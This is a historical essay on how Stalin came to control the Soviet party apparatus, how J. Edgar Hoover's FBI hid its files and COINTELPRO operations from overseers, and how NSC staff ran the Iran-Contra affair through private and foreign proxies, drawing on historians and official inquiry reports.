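Trotsky was the first of Stalin's rivals to lose. In his letter of 8 October 1923, available as *Trotsky Protests Bureaucratization*, he wrote that the appointment of provincial secretaries "is now the rule" and made them practically independent of their local organisations. A special meeting of the Central Committee on 25 October condemned the forty-six signatories. According to *Documents of the 1923 opposition*, Preobrazhensky presented a six-point plan for democracy within the party, but the meeting didn't discuss it. In December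 the leaders made some concessions in a resolution promising that future elections would refresh the party's offices "from below." Trotsky accepted the resolution but within days began publishing articles that went further. In *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, James Harris (2017) uses Politburo papers to show how much this angered colleagues who had held meetings at Trotsky's flat while he was ill to reach a compromise. A party conference condemned the opposition in January 1924, and a year later Trotsky lost command of the army.

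Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin in 1925. At the party Congress that December, Kamenev denounced the general secretary's near-dictatorial powers and said that the Secretariat decided policy in practice. Trotsky had been complaining since 1923 that Stalin and his allies, then including Kamenev, settled the important questions before the Politburo met. The delegates voted against the new opposition by 559 to 65. The opposition's votes came overwhelmingly from Leningrad, where Zinoviev ran the party, and the leadership soon replaced his people there. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Trotsky in 1926. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory describes a Politburo meeting of September 1927 at which this United Opposition demanded that its platform go before the coming Congress alongside Stalin's. The argument was open and foul-mouthed, and Stalin won it with the support of Rykov and Bukharin. Trotsky and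 Zinoviev had been expelled from the party by mid-November.

Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky fell out with Stalin in 1928, when he began taking grain from the peasants by force. This time he used the party's watchdog, the Central Control Commission, against his opponents. The commission was supposed to be neutral in political disputes, and nobody could belong to both it and a party committee, so that it could investigate even members of the Central Committee. But as J. Arch Getty points out in *Pragmatists and Puritans* (1997), its leaders in the 1920s were all loyal to Stalin. One of them, Valerian Kuibyshev, had come straight from Stalin's Secretariat. The commission treated dissent as a breach of discipline. It met jointly with the Central Committee thirteen times during the decade, and Stalin's side used the commission's votes to enlarge majorities against the oppositions. Rees adds that in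 1928 Stalin outmanoeuvred Bukharin's group in the Politburo by giving votes to the commission's leading members, who were entitled to attend but not to vote. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

The rule against overlapping membership had kept the two bodies formally separate, but it did not restrict who chose the commission's leaders. If one faction dominated the Congress, it could choose its own supporters for both bodies.

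### Were the secretaries Stalin's men?

Daniels (1957), in *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923*, studied how the party's machinery developed in these years. Daniels later gave the circular relationship between the secretaries and the Congress its usual name, the "circular flow of power". Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, summarises the idea as an exchange in which Stalin appointed the secretaries and gave them security of tenure, and they voted for him at Congresses in return. On this account, he built a personal following and used it to remove his rivals.

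The evidence for the first half of the exchange is good. Podsheldolkin's count and Stalin's reports show that the centre placed many officials, including about half of the provincial secretaries in the months before the fight with Trotsky. They don't show why the centre chose these officials or how they voted. Podsheldolkin says Stalin imposed men personally loyal to him, but supports this with Stalin's remark about officials who accept directives as their own. Stalin was talking about the party's directives, and almost any manager might say the same about his staff.

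Harris went through the Secretariat's records and found very little evidence that it appointed people for their loyalty to Stalin. He describes an office that could barely cope. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than half a million by the mid-1920s, local government was in chaos, and according to one document in the files, officials were assigning people "completely blindly". This is believable, since 10,000 postings a year is about 27 a day.

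But that average combines minor posts with the ones that mattered. Even if all of Podsheldolkin's 191 provincial secretaries had been new to the job, the Secretariat would have had to consider about three a week. It could have chosen those carefully while placing thousands of minor officials blindly, but whether it did is unknown. Stalin might not have recorded that he chose a man for his loyalty, although a policy applied to hundreds of people should have left more traces than Harris found.

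Harris explains the secretaries' votes differently, drawing partly on provincial archives in Ukraine and the Urals. Local officials were trying to collect taxes and restart factories with poorly educated staff, and feuds among them often brought work to a standstill. Higher offices usually dealt with these feuds by transferring the people involved. Trotsky wanted party members to elect every committee and the centre to stop making appointments. A provincial secretary could expect more feuds under that system and might well lose his job, so he had his own reasons to support the majority in Moscow, whatever he thought of Stalin.

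Local leaders sometimes opposed Stalin when their interests diverged from his. In 1925 the Leningrad delegates followed Zinoviev, who controlled their careers, rather than Stalin. Nikolai Uglanov joined the central Secretariat in August 1924 and ran the Moscow party for the majority against Trotsky and then Zinoviev, but in 1928 he sided with Bukharin and lost his post. Neither case looks like personal loyalty to Stalin, but in both he could replace the people who had opposed him, and their successors would have known that they owed him their jobs.

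Rees also thinks historians may have exaggerated the role of the Secretariat and the Orgburo, partly because Stalin stopped attending their formal meetings from 1929. By then he had already won and had left trusted deputies in charge, so his absence reveals little about the role these bodies played in 1923 or 1925. Rees's evidence about Stalin's standing among insiders matters more, because it suggests that many delegates supported him without any pressure. They may have thought him the most capable leader available, or preferred his policies.

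Harris's objection therefore defeats the claim that Stalin packed the party with personal followers, at least on present evidence, but much of the loop could work without personal loyalty. Whether or not they liked Stalin, the secretaries needed only to prefer appointment by superiors to elections in which members could vote them out, and he was the most prominent defender of appointment. Harris accepts that the leaders sincerely thought elections premature, and he cites their efforts to train new officials and remove corrupt ones. He also observes that there was "never a shortage of reasons to put it off." The leaders had little reason to end an emergency measure that benefited them, and they also decided when the emergency was over.

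The party really was short of competent staff, and free elections for every post in 1923 might have done the damage that the secretaries predicted. A narrower rule could have kept central postings but weakened the centre's hold over the Congress, for instance by barring officials whom the centre had posted from serving as delegates and having members elect the delegates by secret ballot. Secretaries would still have had influence, but they would have found it harder to punish a hostile vote. No leading faction had an interest in such a rule while it was winning, and Zinoviev and Kamenev took up party democracy only after they had begun to lose.

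Controlling appointments did not give Stalin full control of the men he had placed. In 1934 he complained to the party congress about provincial chiefs who thought that central decisions "were not written for them, but for fools." The Central Committee elected at that congress announced its new Politburo, Orgburo and Secretariat as usual, but Stephen Wheatcroft notes in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny* that it listed no separate election of a general secretary.

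## J. Edgar Hoover and control of the FBI's files, 1924–1972

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US Justice Department's detective and domestic intelligence agency, for 48 years. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone put him in charge of what was then the Bureau of Investigation in May 1924, and he held the post until he died in May 1972. No law protected him from dismissal, and any of the eight presidents he served under could have replaced him, whereas Stalin's colleagues no longer had the votes to remove Stalin by 1929. But most of what Hoover's superiors knew about the bureau came from reports and files that its own staff wrote, stored and sometimes destroyed.

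Stone wanted the bureau to investigate crimes and leave political opinions alone. He warned in 1924 that a secret police could commit abuses that are "not always quickly apprehended or understood." Most of the evidence that he was right comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) blamed the agencies for hiding improper work from their superiors, and blamed the superiors equally for giving vague orders and asking few questions.

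### The people who were meant to watch

The attorney general was Hoover's legal superior, but the Justice Department let the FBI withhold its raw files and the names of its informants. As early as 1940, Hoover could deflect the department's questions by citing the risk of leaks. The Church Committee found that in 1972 the attorney general did not know whether the FBI had written guidelines for its intelligence work. The department's Internal Security Division was responsible for supervising that work, but two former FBI officials ran the division from 1959 to 1970. In 1964 the division told the FBI that there was too little evidence of lawbreaking by one group, but the FBI kept investigating it. Two years later an FBI official suggested putting the department "on record again," and the department approved the investigation, although nothing significant about the group had changed.

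Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in 1965 and 1966, told the committee that Hoover was "uniquely successful in having it both ways." The attorney general was nominally Hoover's superior and took public responsibility for the bureau's work, but Hoover's popularity protected him from the attorney general. Hoover had also dealt directly with the White House since Franklin Roosevelt's time. When President Truman tried to coordinate domestic intelligence through a committee in 1949, Hoover became its chairman.

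Congress controlled the bureau's budget, and Hoover regularly briefed a House appropriations subcommittee. In 1958 he told its members that the FBI had a program to "disorganize and disrupt" the Communist Party. In 1962 he described getting hall bookings cancelled at the last minute and packing audiences with anticommunists. He apparently told them more about such operations than he told the Justice Department or the White House, and an FBI official who went with him recalled "no critical comment." The subcommittee's chairman, John Rooney, said on television in 1971 that the FBI had passed him surveillance material on the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. Asked if that was proper, he replied, "Why not?" These congressmen knew about such operations and had the power to cut the budget, but they had little reason to object. The briefings that the Church Committee cites concerned Communists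 and the Ku Klux Klan, whom few voters wanted them to defend.

A Senate subcommittee under Edward Long came closer to a real inquiry in 1966, during its investigation of electronic surveillance. Two FBI officials brought Long a statement clearing the bureau, which they wanted him to issue as his own. He apparently never used it, but he promised not to embarrass the FBI and agreed not to call its people as witnesses. Soon afterwards Hoover halved the number of wiretaps, and in July he banned break-ins. One subordinate guessed that the inquiry had prompted the cut in wiretaps. If so, the subcommittee changed the bureau's behaviour even after backing down, because Hoover couldn't count on it to stay quiet.

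Courts saw the least of the FBI's work, because a judge could exclude illegally gathered evidence only if prosecutors tried to use it. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it classed as "subversive." Their main legal basis was laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government, but the Justice Department had prosecuted nobody under those laws since 1957. Without a trial, no defence lawyer could ask how the bureau had got its information. People whose letters agents had opened did not know it had happened, so they had no reason to complain.

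### Old orders, read broadly

The executive branch set up the FBI's intelligence work in 1936 without waiting for Congress, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976). Roosevelt, Truman and Eisenhower all told the bureau to investigate "subversive activities," but neither they nor their attorneys general defined the phrase. Attorney General Robert Jackson warned in 1940 that the law had definite standards for murder but none for subversion, and that people in office tend to see subversion in anyone who wants to replace them.

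Katzenbach testified that Hoover considered an activity authorized if any attorney general had ever approved it in any circumstances. It could even be enough that one of them had received a memo from which he might have inferred the activity. Katzenbach acknowledged that this might seem reasonable to the permanent head of a large bureaucracy, but a new attorney general could hardly answer for everything in his predecessors' papers.

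In October 1963, Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap on Martin Luther King Jr. at his current address or "any future address to which he may move." The FBI took this to cover three hotel rooms and the homes of friends with whom King stayed. Kennedy had asked for an evaluation after 60 days, but the FBI never sent one and he never complained. The assassination of his brother, President John F. Kennedy, a month after the wiretap began may explain his silence for the first few months. The FBI was still relying on his approval in April 1965.

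Wiretaps needed the attorney general's approval, but the Church Committee found that break-ins, mail opening and hidden microphones did not. In 1954 the Supreme Court condemned the use of a microphone in a defendant's bedroom. Within weeks the attorney general told the FBI that he did not think the ruling applied to national security, and left the matter to the bureau's "intelligent restraint." Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach extended the approval rule to microphones in 1965, but he let the FBI seek approval afterward in emergencies. He later initialled three notices about microphones already in place against Martin Luther King Jr., and testified that he could not remember seeing them.

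### What the FBI filed, and where

FBI agents wrote nearly everything down, which let headquarters supervise them closely but also left evidence for anyone with a subpoena. Hoover therefore kept some papers in a separate file in his own office. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) reports that he started it soon after taking charge. In 1941 he described its contents as items "believed inadvisable to be included in the general files." Clerks did not enter these papers in the central index, so a search would not find them. When Hoover died, the file held 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. It included derogatory material on Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, along with papers on break-ins that FBI officials called "clearly illegal."

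The FBI had a special procedure for records of break-ins. *F.B.I. Burglaries* (Buchen, 1976), a memo from President Ford's counsel with pages of the Church Committee's report attached, describes it. Hoover or his deputy, Clyde Tolson, approved each break-in. The authorising memo went to an assistant director's office under the heading "Do Not File," and staff later destroyed it. The head of the local FBI office kept his own note in a safe until the yearly inspection, when an inspector checked that headquarters had approved the break-in, and then that note was destroyed too. The inspections gave Hoover effective oversight of the local offices but left almost nothing for an outside monitor to find.

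John McDermott, an assistant director, gave a more innocent explanation at a House hearing in December 1975. According to Tiernan's summary in *Inquiry Into the Destruction of Former FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover's Files*, he testified that "Do Not File" marked routine or redundant memos and saved paper. McDermott conceded that the label could also help a cover-up. It may well have had both uses, but a 1966 internal memo states that the FBI did not seek outside approval for break-ins because they were illegal.

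The Church Committee's main counts for the FBI were as follows.

| What the FBI did or kept | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic intelligence files at headquarters | Over 500,000 | Held in 1975 |
| First-class letters opened and photographed in eight cities | At least 130,000 | 1940–1966 |
| People listed for detention in a national emergency | At least 26,000 at one point | 1950s |
| Break-ins against at least 14 domestic groups | At least 238 | 1942–1968 |

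The figure for break-ins is the least reliable, because the FBI compiled it from agents' memories and the files that those memories led to. The bureau admitted that the list was incomplete, and it gave no number for three other targets that agents had entered repeatedly. It also told the committee that Hoover had ended the practice in 1966, apart from one apparently unauthorised break-in in 1968. But in March 1976, the month before the committee published its report, documents about break-ins in the 1970s turned up in New York, where the former head of the FBI's office had kept them in his own file. The bureau's new director, Clarence Kelley, had publicly said much the same as the bureau told the committee, and Buchen thought that people inside the bureau might have misled him.

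Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a second office file in the weeks after his death, as he had instructed. She testified that it held only personal correspondence. Theoharis and Schipper doubt this, because eight folders that Hoover moved out of the file in late 1971 all concerned official business, including the "Do Not File" procedure. Gandy said that she and a colleague had checked the rest and found nothing official, which nobody can now verify. Richard Kleindienst, the acting attorney general, had ordered the director's offices locked on the day Hoover died, but an FBI official locked only Hoover's personal office, and Kleindienst never followed up.

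### COINTELPRO, 1956–1971

In 1956 the FBI, which was already watching the Communist Party, began a program to disrupt it. The bureau called such work COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program." The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) covers five programs, which targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the New Left, a loose label for student and antiwar radicals.

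Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed those members to attack. The campaign against King was separate from the five programs but used similar methods. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms for nearly two years. The bureau also mailed him a recording with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

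The FBI later claimed that its superiors had known about some of its disruption programs. In 1958 Hoover wrote to President Eisenhower and his attorney general about a program to promote disruption among Communists, and he described it in some detail to the cabinet. The incoming Kennedy administration got one paragraph about it in a five-page letter. In 1967 Attorney General Ramsey Clark received ten pages on the FBI's "accomplishments" against the Klan, with a reference to informants "provoking scandal" buried inside. He did not recall reading it. The Church Committee concluded that the FBI had never clearly described a program to an attorney general and asked him to approve it. The bureau did not claim any outside approval for three of the five programs.

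Officials also ignored warnings. In 1964 a reporter told Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, that the FBI was offering the press damaging material on King. Marshall asked the bureau about it, and an FBI official told him that Hoover considered him a "damned liar." Later that year Marshall and Katzenbach took a similar report to President Johnson, who promised to contact Hoover, but neither man learned whether Johnson did.

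The Justice Department did not investigate COINTELPRO until 1974, three years after its existence became public, and its review committee agreed to work from summaries that the FBI had prepared. According to one summary, an anonymous letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, would "drive a wedge" between the gang and the Black Panthers. In the original memo, the FBI described the gang as prone to shooting, proposed telling its leader that the Panthers had a "hit" out for him, and noted that this might lead to reprisals. The reviewers had the authority to request the original, but they relied on the summary, which did not show that the FBI had risked getting somebody killed.

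### Blackmail, and what presidents wanted

The best-known explanation for Hoover's long career is that he blackmailed politicians. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* documents much of what blackmail would have required. The bureau summarised what its files held on every newly elected governor and member of Congress, and used the summaries in its dealings with Congress. The official in charge said these dealings included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI." Many members believed the bureau had a file on each of them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could restrict public men as effectively as surveillance itself.

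None of this shows that Hoover threatened to publish information unless a politician did what he wanted, and he may not have needed to. He once passed Robert Kennedy a report that a group planned to publish allegations about President Kennedy's personal life. The warning was useful, but it also let both brothers know what Hoover had heard. Another common story is that Hoover switched off wiretaps before he testified to Congress so that he could report a low number. The Church Committee confirmed one such occasion but found no general pattern.

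The historian Beverly Gage, who wrote a biography of Hoover, accepts that he was skilled at intimidation but thinks this explains too little of his influence. She argued in NPR's *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022) that presidents, members of Congress and much of the public knew a good deal about what he was doing and approved of it until near the end of his life. According to a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, she found no evidence that his influence rested on blackmail. In a rebuttal in The Washington Times (2022), another writer on the bureau insists that Hoover did use secret files to keep his job. The American Scholar's *Head of the State* takes a position between the two, arguing that the files were a weapon because Hoover so seldom used them.

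Ample evidence shows that presidents valued Hoover's services. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent critical telegrams to the White House. Johnson asked the FBI to check the Senate staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater, and received reports on the tactics of civil rights delegates at that year's Democratic convention. Johnson also exempted Hoover from compulsory retirement at seventy. Nixon's aides received political gossip from wiretaps on seventeen officials and journalists. The Church Committee found that Hoover served both parties, which strengthened the bureau no matter which was in power.

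These favours could later give Hoover leverage over the people who had asked for them. In 1967 a White House aide told the FBI's Cartha DeLoach that Johnson wanted no record of a politically sensitive request. DeLoach wrote a memo anyway, because he felt White House instructions "should be a matter of record." By 1971 Nixon wanted Hoover to retire, but he worried aloud that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me." Gage's explanation fits most of the 48 years better than blackmail does. In the last year or so, Nixon's fear probably mattered too, and it came partly from his own requests.

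### How it came out

On 8 March 1971, a small group of antiwar activists broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers. Most refused to print them, but the *Washington Post* checked that they were genuine and ran the story on its front page. At the end of April the FBI ended the COINTELPRO programs, but it left open the possibility of similar action in exceptional cases if it could ensure "absolute secrecy."

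One of the stolen papers contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO." Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, asked the government what it meant, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained the first documents in December 1973. The Socialist Workers Party also sued the government in 1973, and a court awarded it $264,000 in 1986. By late 1974 the Watergate scandal had forced Nixon from office, and newspaper reports of domestic spying by the CIA led the Senate to set up Church's committee in January 1975.

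People had complained about the FBI for years but had no documents to prove their case. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the Church Committee, admitted that members of his family had told him what the FBI was doing and that he had assured them they were wrong. The committee found that many illegal or abusive programs stopped only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. The people who exposed COINTELPRO had to commit a burglary to do it.

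### The reforms of the 1970s

In 1968 Congress required Senate confirmation for Hoover's successors, and in 1976 it limited each director to a single ten-year term. The limit prevents another 48-year career but does not stop a president from dismissing a director early, as Clinton did in 1993 and Trump did in 2017.

Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that required specific facts suggesting violence and lawbreaking for a full domestic security investigation. The number of open investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to about 600 in September 1976, though most of the decline came before the guidelines took effect. Levi's successors could rewrite the guidelines without Congress's approval, and several did. The 2008 version let agents open preliminary inquiries, called assessments, without any factual basis for suspicion.

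The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created one in 1977. The committees did not stop the FBI from investigating an American group opposed to US policy in El Salvador between 1981 and 1985. The full story came out in 1988, when lawyers for the activists obtained the files under the Freedom of Information Act. The Senate committee then investigated and called the episode a serious failure of FBI management. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks described congressional oversight of intelligence as "dysfunctional."

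The Supreme Court ruled in June 1972, weeks after Hoover's death, that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds. In 1978 Congress created a special court to rule on wiretap requests for foreign spies and their suspected American agents. Its judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side, so they depend on the FBI to report facts that weaken its case. In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications to the court.

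A 1988 extension of the Inspector General Act of 1978 created the Justice Department's office of inspector general. In 2019, the inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff then selected 29 applications from other cases. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, though the department judged very few of these material. The inspectors found the problems by comparing the applications with FBI files that the judges had not seen.

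## The Iran-Contra affair and the use of private and foreign proxies

Between 1984 and 1986, staff of the US National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign policy, kept a rebel army in Nicaragua supplied after Congress had banned military aid to it. They paid for part of this with the proceeds of secret missile sales to Iran. The NSC staff gave much of their work to private companies and foreign governments, whose records Congress did not routinely see, whereas Hoover had kept his most sensitive papers inside the FBI, where investigators eventually found many of them.

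The fullest account comes from Lawrence Walsh. A panel of judges appointed him independent counsel in December 1986 to investigate the affair and prosecute any crimes. *Iran/contra*, one part of his office's final report, describes the events, and other parts cover the money and the trials.

### What Congress had banned

President Ronald Reagan opposed the Sandinistas, the left-wing movement that had ruled Nicaragua since 1979, and the CIA was supporting the contras, the rebels fighting them. Many House Democrats distrusted the contras, and in late 1982 Congress passed the first of the Boland Amendments, a series of limits on aid to the contras named after Representative Edward Boland of Massachusetts. It barred the CIA from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua", so the CIA could comply by naming some other purpose. A year later Congress capped aid at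 $24 million. In April 1984 news broke that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbours, which ended any chance of raising the cap.

The version that Reagan signed in October 1984 was much stricter. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other "agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from using any money available to them to support anyone's military operations in Nicaragua, even indirectly.

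Other laws required the president to approve each covert operation in a document called a finding, and required the executive to notify the intelligence committees that Congress had set up after the scandals of the 1970s. If the executive did not notify them in advance, it had to do so in a "timely fashion." *Above the Written Law* (McPherson, 2024) quotes Boland explaining that legislators had expected to hear within a very short time because they assumed goodwill on both sides. The Boland Amendments carried no criminal penalties.

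Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1984 ban covered the NSC. Bretton Sciaroni, counsel to a board that advised the president on the legality of intelligence work, argued in September 1985 that it did not. The NSC coordinated policy and did not carry it out, he wrote, and it was missing from the statutory list of intelligence agencies. Congress could easily have named it. But Reagan's own executive order described the NSC as the highest body directing intelligence work. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said its members had drafted the ban broadly to cover the NSC.

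Hamilton's reading fits the words better. Sciaroni also wrote without knowing the facts. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, the NSC official running the operation, later admitted withholding them from the board. North had written in a memo that Congress clearly meant to deny the contras any direct or indirect military support.

### Moving the work

Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the contras alive "body and soul" and to obey the law. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Chapter 27* calls these "two virtually incompatible objectives." McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine officer on his staff. CIA director William Casey was happy to hand over the agency's role.

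The first money came from Saudi Arabia, which McFarlane had persuaded by May 1984 to give the contras $1 million a month. It later doubled the payments, which totalled $32 million. In June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan and his senior advisers that seeking money from other countries might be an impeachable offence. McFarlane agreed that nobody should approach a foreign government until they had a legal opinion, but he did not mention that he had already got money from the Saudis. The attorney general thought other countries could contribute if they spent their own funds and the United States did not repay them.

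North also recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, to buy weapons. At first the contras paid him out of the Saudi money. In June 1985 North told contra leaders that donations would go directly to the companies of Secord and his business partner, Albert Hakim. Their network, which members called the Enterprise, soon had planes, crews and a secret airstrip in Costa Rica. One of its contractors was also flying legal humanitarian aid for the State Department. Alan Fiers, who ran the CIA's Central American task force, described the crews as working for the department's aid office by day and for "private benefactors" by night.

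Congress could control the operation's budget only if the money came from the Treasury. By using donors' money, North took away Congress's main source of power over the operation and left the agencies it normally questioned with little to report. But the operation still used government resources, including CIA intelligence, encryption devices from the National Security Agency, and North's working hours. Boland had told the House in 1984 that the ban extended to salaries, so the donations did not make the operation legal.

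### The money from Iran

In 1985 militants with ties to Iran were holding several Americans hostage in Lebanon. Hoping to free them, President Reagan let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran despite a US embargo. That November a CIA-owned airline flew 18 of the missiles to Tehran, although Reagan had not signed a finding, the presidential authorisation that the law required for covert CIA operations. On 5 December he signed one that retroactively approved the CIA's role and directed that Congress not be told.

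In January 1986 President Reagan approved direct sales of arms to Iran from US stocks, with Richard Secord as the go-between. The CIA's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, interpreted "timely" notice to Congress as notice after the operation had succeeded. This set no deadline, and more than nine months later Congress had still not been told.

North and Secord made their profit by quoting different prices to each side. In January 1986 Iran's broker agreed to pay $10,000 for each TOW anti-tank missile. North told the Pentagon and the CIA that Secord would receive only $6,000 per missile, and the Pentagon charged $3,700. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces the money through three sets of sales.

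| Sales in 1986 | Received by the Enterprise | Passed on to the US | Expenses | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TOWs to Iran, February | $10.0m | $3.7m | $0.7m | $5.6m |
| HAWK anti-aircraft missile parts to Iran and 508 TOWs to Israel, May–August | $16.7m | $6.5m | $1.0m | $9.2m |
| 500 TOWs to Iran, October | $3.6m | $2.0m | Under $0.2m | $1.5m |
| Total | $30.3m | $12.2m | $2.1m | About $16m |

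The columns do not add up exactly because some of these figures are approximate. Walsh argued that the $16 million belonged to the government because the Enterprise had sold government property as the government's agent.

Little of the money from the arms sales can be traced to the contras. Secord and Hakim mixed money from every source in one Swiss account, so Walsh had to estimate the contras' share by subtraction. After the February sale, the Enterprise spent at least $6.7 million on the contras, but donors had given only $3.1 million for that purpose. The other $3.6 million must have come from the arms sales, and he thought the true figure was at least $1.1 million higher. In all, more than $47 million from the Iran and contra operations passed through the Swiss accounts. Secord and Hakim each took about $2 million in benefits, as well as large amounts of cash.

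The secrecy also made it easy to cheat the people the Enterprise was supposed to serve. Secord and Hakim set up a shell company with almost the same name as their Portuguese arms supplier, so that their mark-ups would look like payments to the supplier. In 1986 the CIA bought a shipload of weapons without knowing that they belonged to the Enterprise. The Enterprise had paid $3.1 million for them and recovered $1.2 million, but the partners still shared $861,000 in "profits". An ordinary government audit would probably have caught this, but North had kept out both the auditors and Congress.

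### Questions and false answers

In August 1985, after press reports that North was advising the contras and helping to supply them, Representative Michael Barnes wrote to McFarlane to ask whether this was true. Hamilton sent a similar letter. McFarlane had the NSC's files searched, which turned up several memos by North that supported the reports. McFarlane and North discussed altering the memos. McFarlane kept them from Congress and denied the reports in a series of letters. According to Fiers, North said afterwards, "Bud McFarlane just perjured himself for me".

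In June 1986 Representative Ron Coleman introduced a resolution demanding documents about the NSC staff's contacts with the contras and their suppliers. John Poindexter, who had replaced McFarlane, replied that the staff were obeying the letter and spirit of the law. Members of the House intelligence committee then met North, who denied raising money or giving military advice. The members let the resolution die, and Poindexter sent North a message saying "Well done."

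The committee could have subpoenaed the three private citizens whom Coleman's resolution linked to the supply effort, or their records. But that same month the House had approved $100 million in new contra aid, so a majority no longer had much reason to embarrass the contras' supporters. The members also relied on the NSC staff's account of its own conduct.

### A crashed plane and a magazine

On 5 October 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down an Enterprise cargo plane full of weapons. The only survivor, an American, Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors that he worked for the CIA. The wreckage held scores of documents linking the flight to the State Department's aid office and to Americans at an air base in El Salvador. Administration officials truthfully told Congress that Hasenfus did not work for the CIA, but falsely said they did not know whether any US officials were involved. Congress released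 the $100 million twelve days after the crash.

On 3 November *Al-Shiraa*, a Lebanese magazine, reported that McFarlane had made a secret trip to Tehran that May. The speaker of Iran's parliament confirmed it the next day, and the arms sales dominated the news in the United States. Charles Allen, a CIA officer, had already warned his superiors in August that he suspected money from Iran was going to the contras. The warning reached Casey by early October, but nobody passed it on to Congress.

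Attorney General Edwin Meese began an inquiry on 21 November by telephoning Poindexter to ask for the relevant papers. Poindexter then destroyed the signed finding of December 1985, and North spent the evening shredding documents. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, later told Congress that "sometimes you have to go above the written law." The next day two of Meese's lawyers found a memo explaining how the Iranian money would go to the contras. The inquiry uncovered the diversion only because the magazine had forced the administration to investigate and North had overlooked a copy of the memo.

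### Four verdicts

Reagan appointed a commission under former senator John Tower, which reported in February 1987. It mostly blamed lax management and saw little need for new laws, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair*. The commission had worked without the Swiss bank records, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) noted.

The majority of the congressional investigating committees, made up of all the Democrats and three Republican senators, was harsher. Excerpts in Brown University's *The Majority Report* describe "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law" by a small group of officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Let Band of Zealots Control Policy, Report Says*, the majority held Reagan ultimately responsible for letting a "cabal of the zealots" take over policy, but found no direct evidence that he had knowingly joined in deceiving Congress.

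Eight Republicans, including the future vice president Dick Cheney, signed a minority report. They conceded that Reagan and his aides had made mistakes, but they saw no constitutional crisis and no systematic disrespect for the law. They accused the committees of relying on an "aggrandizing theory" of Congress's powers over foreign policy. They also blamed vague wording in the Boland Amendments and said that fear of leaks had made the Iran operation too secretive. Some legal scholars agreed in part, arguing that Congress may refuse to fund a foreign policy but may not attach conditions on funding that take over the president's own powers.

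The minority had a point about the wording, since Congress had changed the rules repeatedly and the Boland Amendments never mentioned the NSC. But a president who thinks a law is unconstitutional can veto it or challenge it openly. Reagan signed the amendments, and his advisers then told Congress that they were obeying them, so neither the courts nor the voters had a chance to judge the constitutional argument. That argument also does little to justify spending the proceeds from government missile sales without an appropriation, which even Shultz thought was wrong.

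The Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations* finds that North and his superiors were carrying out two of Reagan's policies with help from senior officials across the government, and it rejects the idea that they were a cabal. Walsh had much better evidence than the committees about who knew of the arms sales. Between 1990 and 1992 his staff obtained notes by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, White House chief of staff Donald Regan and an aide to Shultz, which those officials had not handed over in 1987. His case about the contras is weaker. He found little evidence that members of the NSC, as opposed to its staff, knew about most of the supply operations, and no credible evidence that Reagan had broken any criminal law. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, called the report's conclusions unfair when it came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Ties Reagan,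 Bush to Iran-Contra Cover-Up* (1994).

Better management in the White House might prevent a similar affair if rogue staff were responsible for this one. But if Walsh was right, the president's own managers were involved, and only people outside their control could have stopped it.

### Prosecutions and pardons

Walsh charged fourteen people. Juries convicted four, seven pleaded guilty, one had his case dismissed over classified evidence, and two were pardoned before trial. Because breaking the Boland Amendments was not a crime, most of the charges concerned false statements, destroyed records, taxes or money. McPherson reports that only one of the fourteen, Thomas Clines, went to prison. Clines bought arms for Secord and had failed to report all of his income.

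An appeals court overturned the two most important convictions, those of North and Poindexter. In 1987 Congress had compelled both men to testify on television under *use immunity*, which barred prosecutors from using their testimony or anything derived from it. Before the broadcasts, Walsh had recorded what many of his witnesses knew, and he kept his own staff from watching. The court still ruled that the trials had not ruled out the possibility that the testimony influenced what witnesses remembered.

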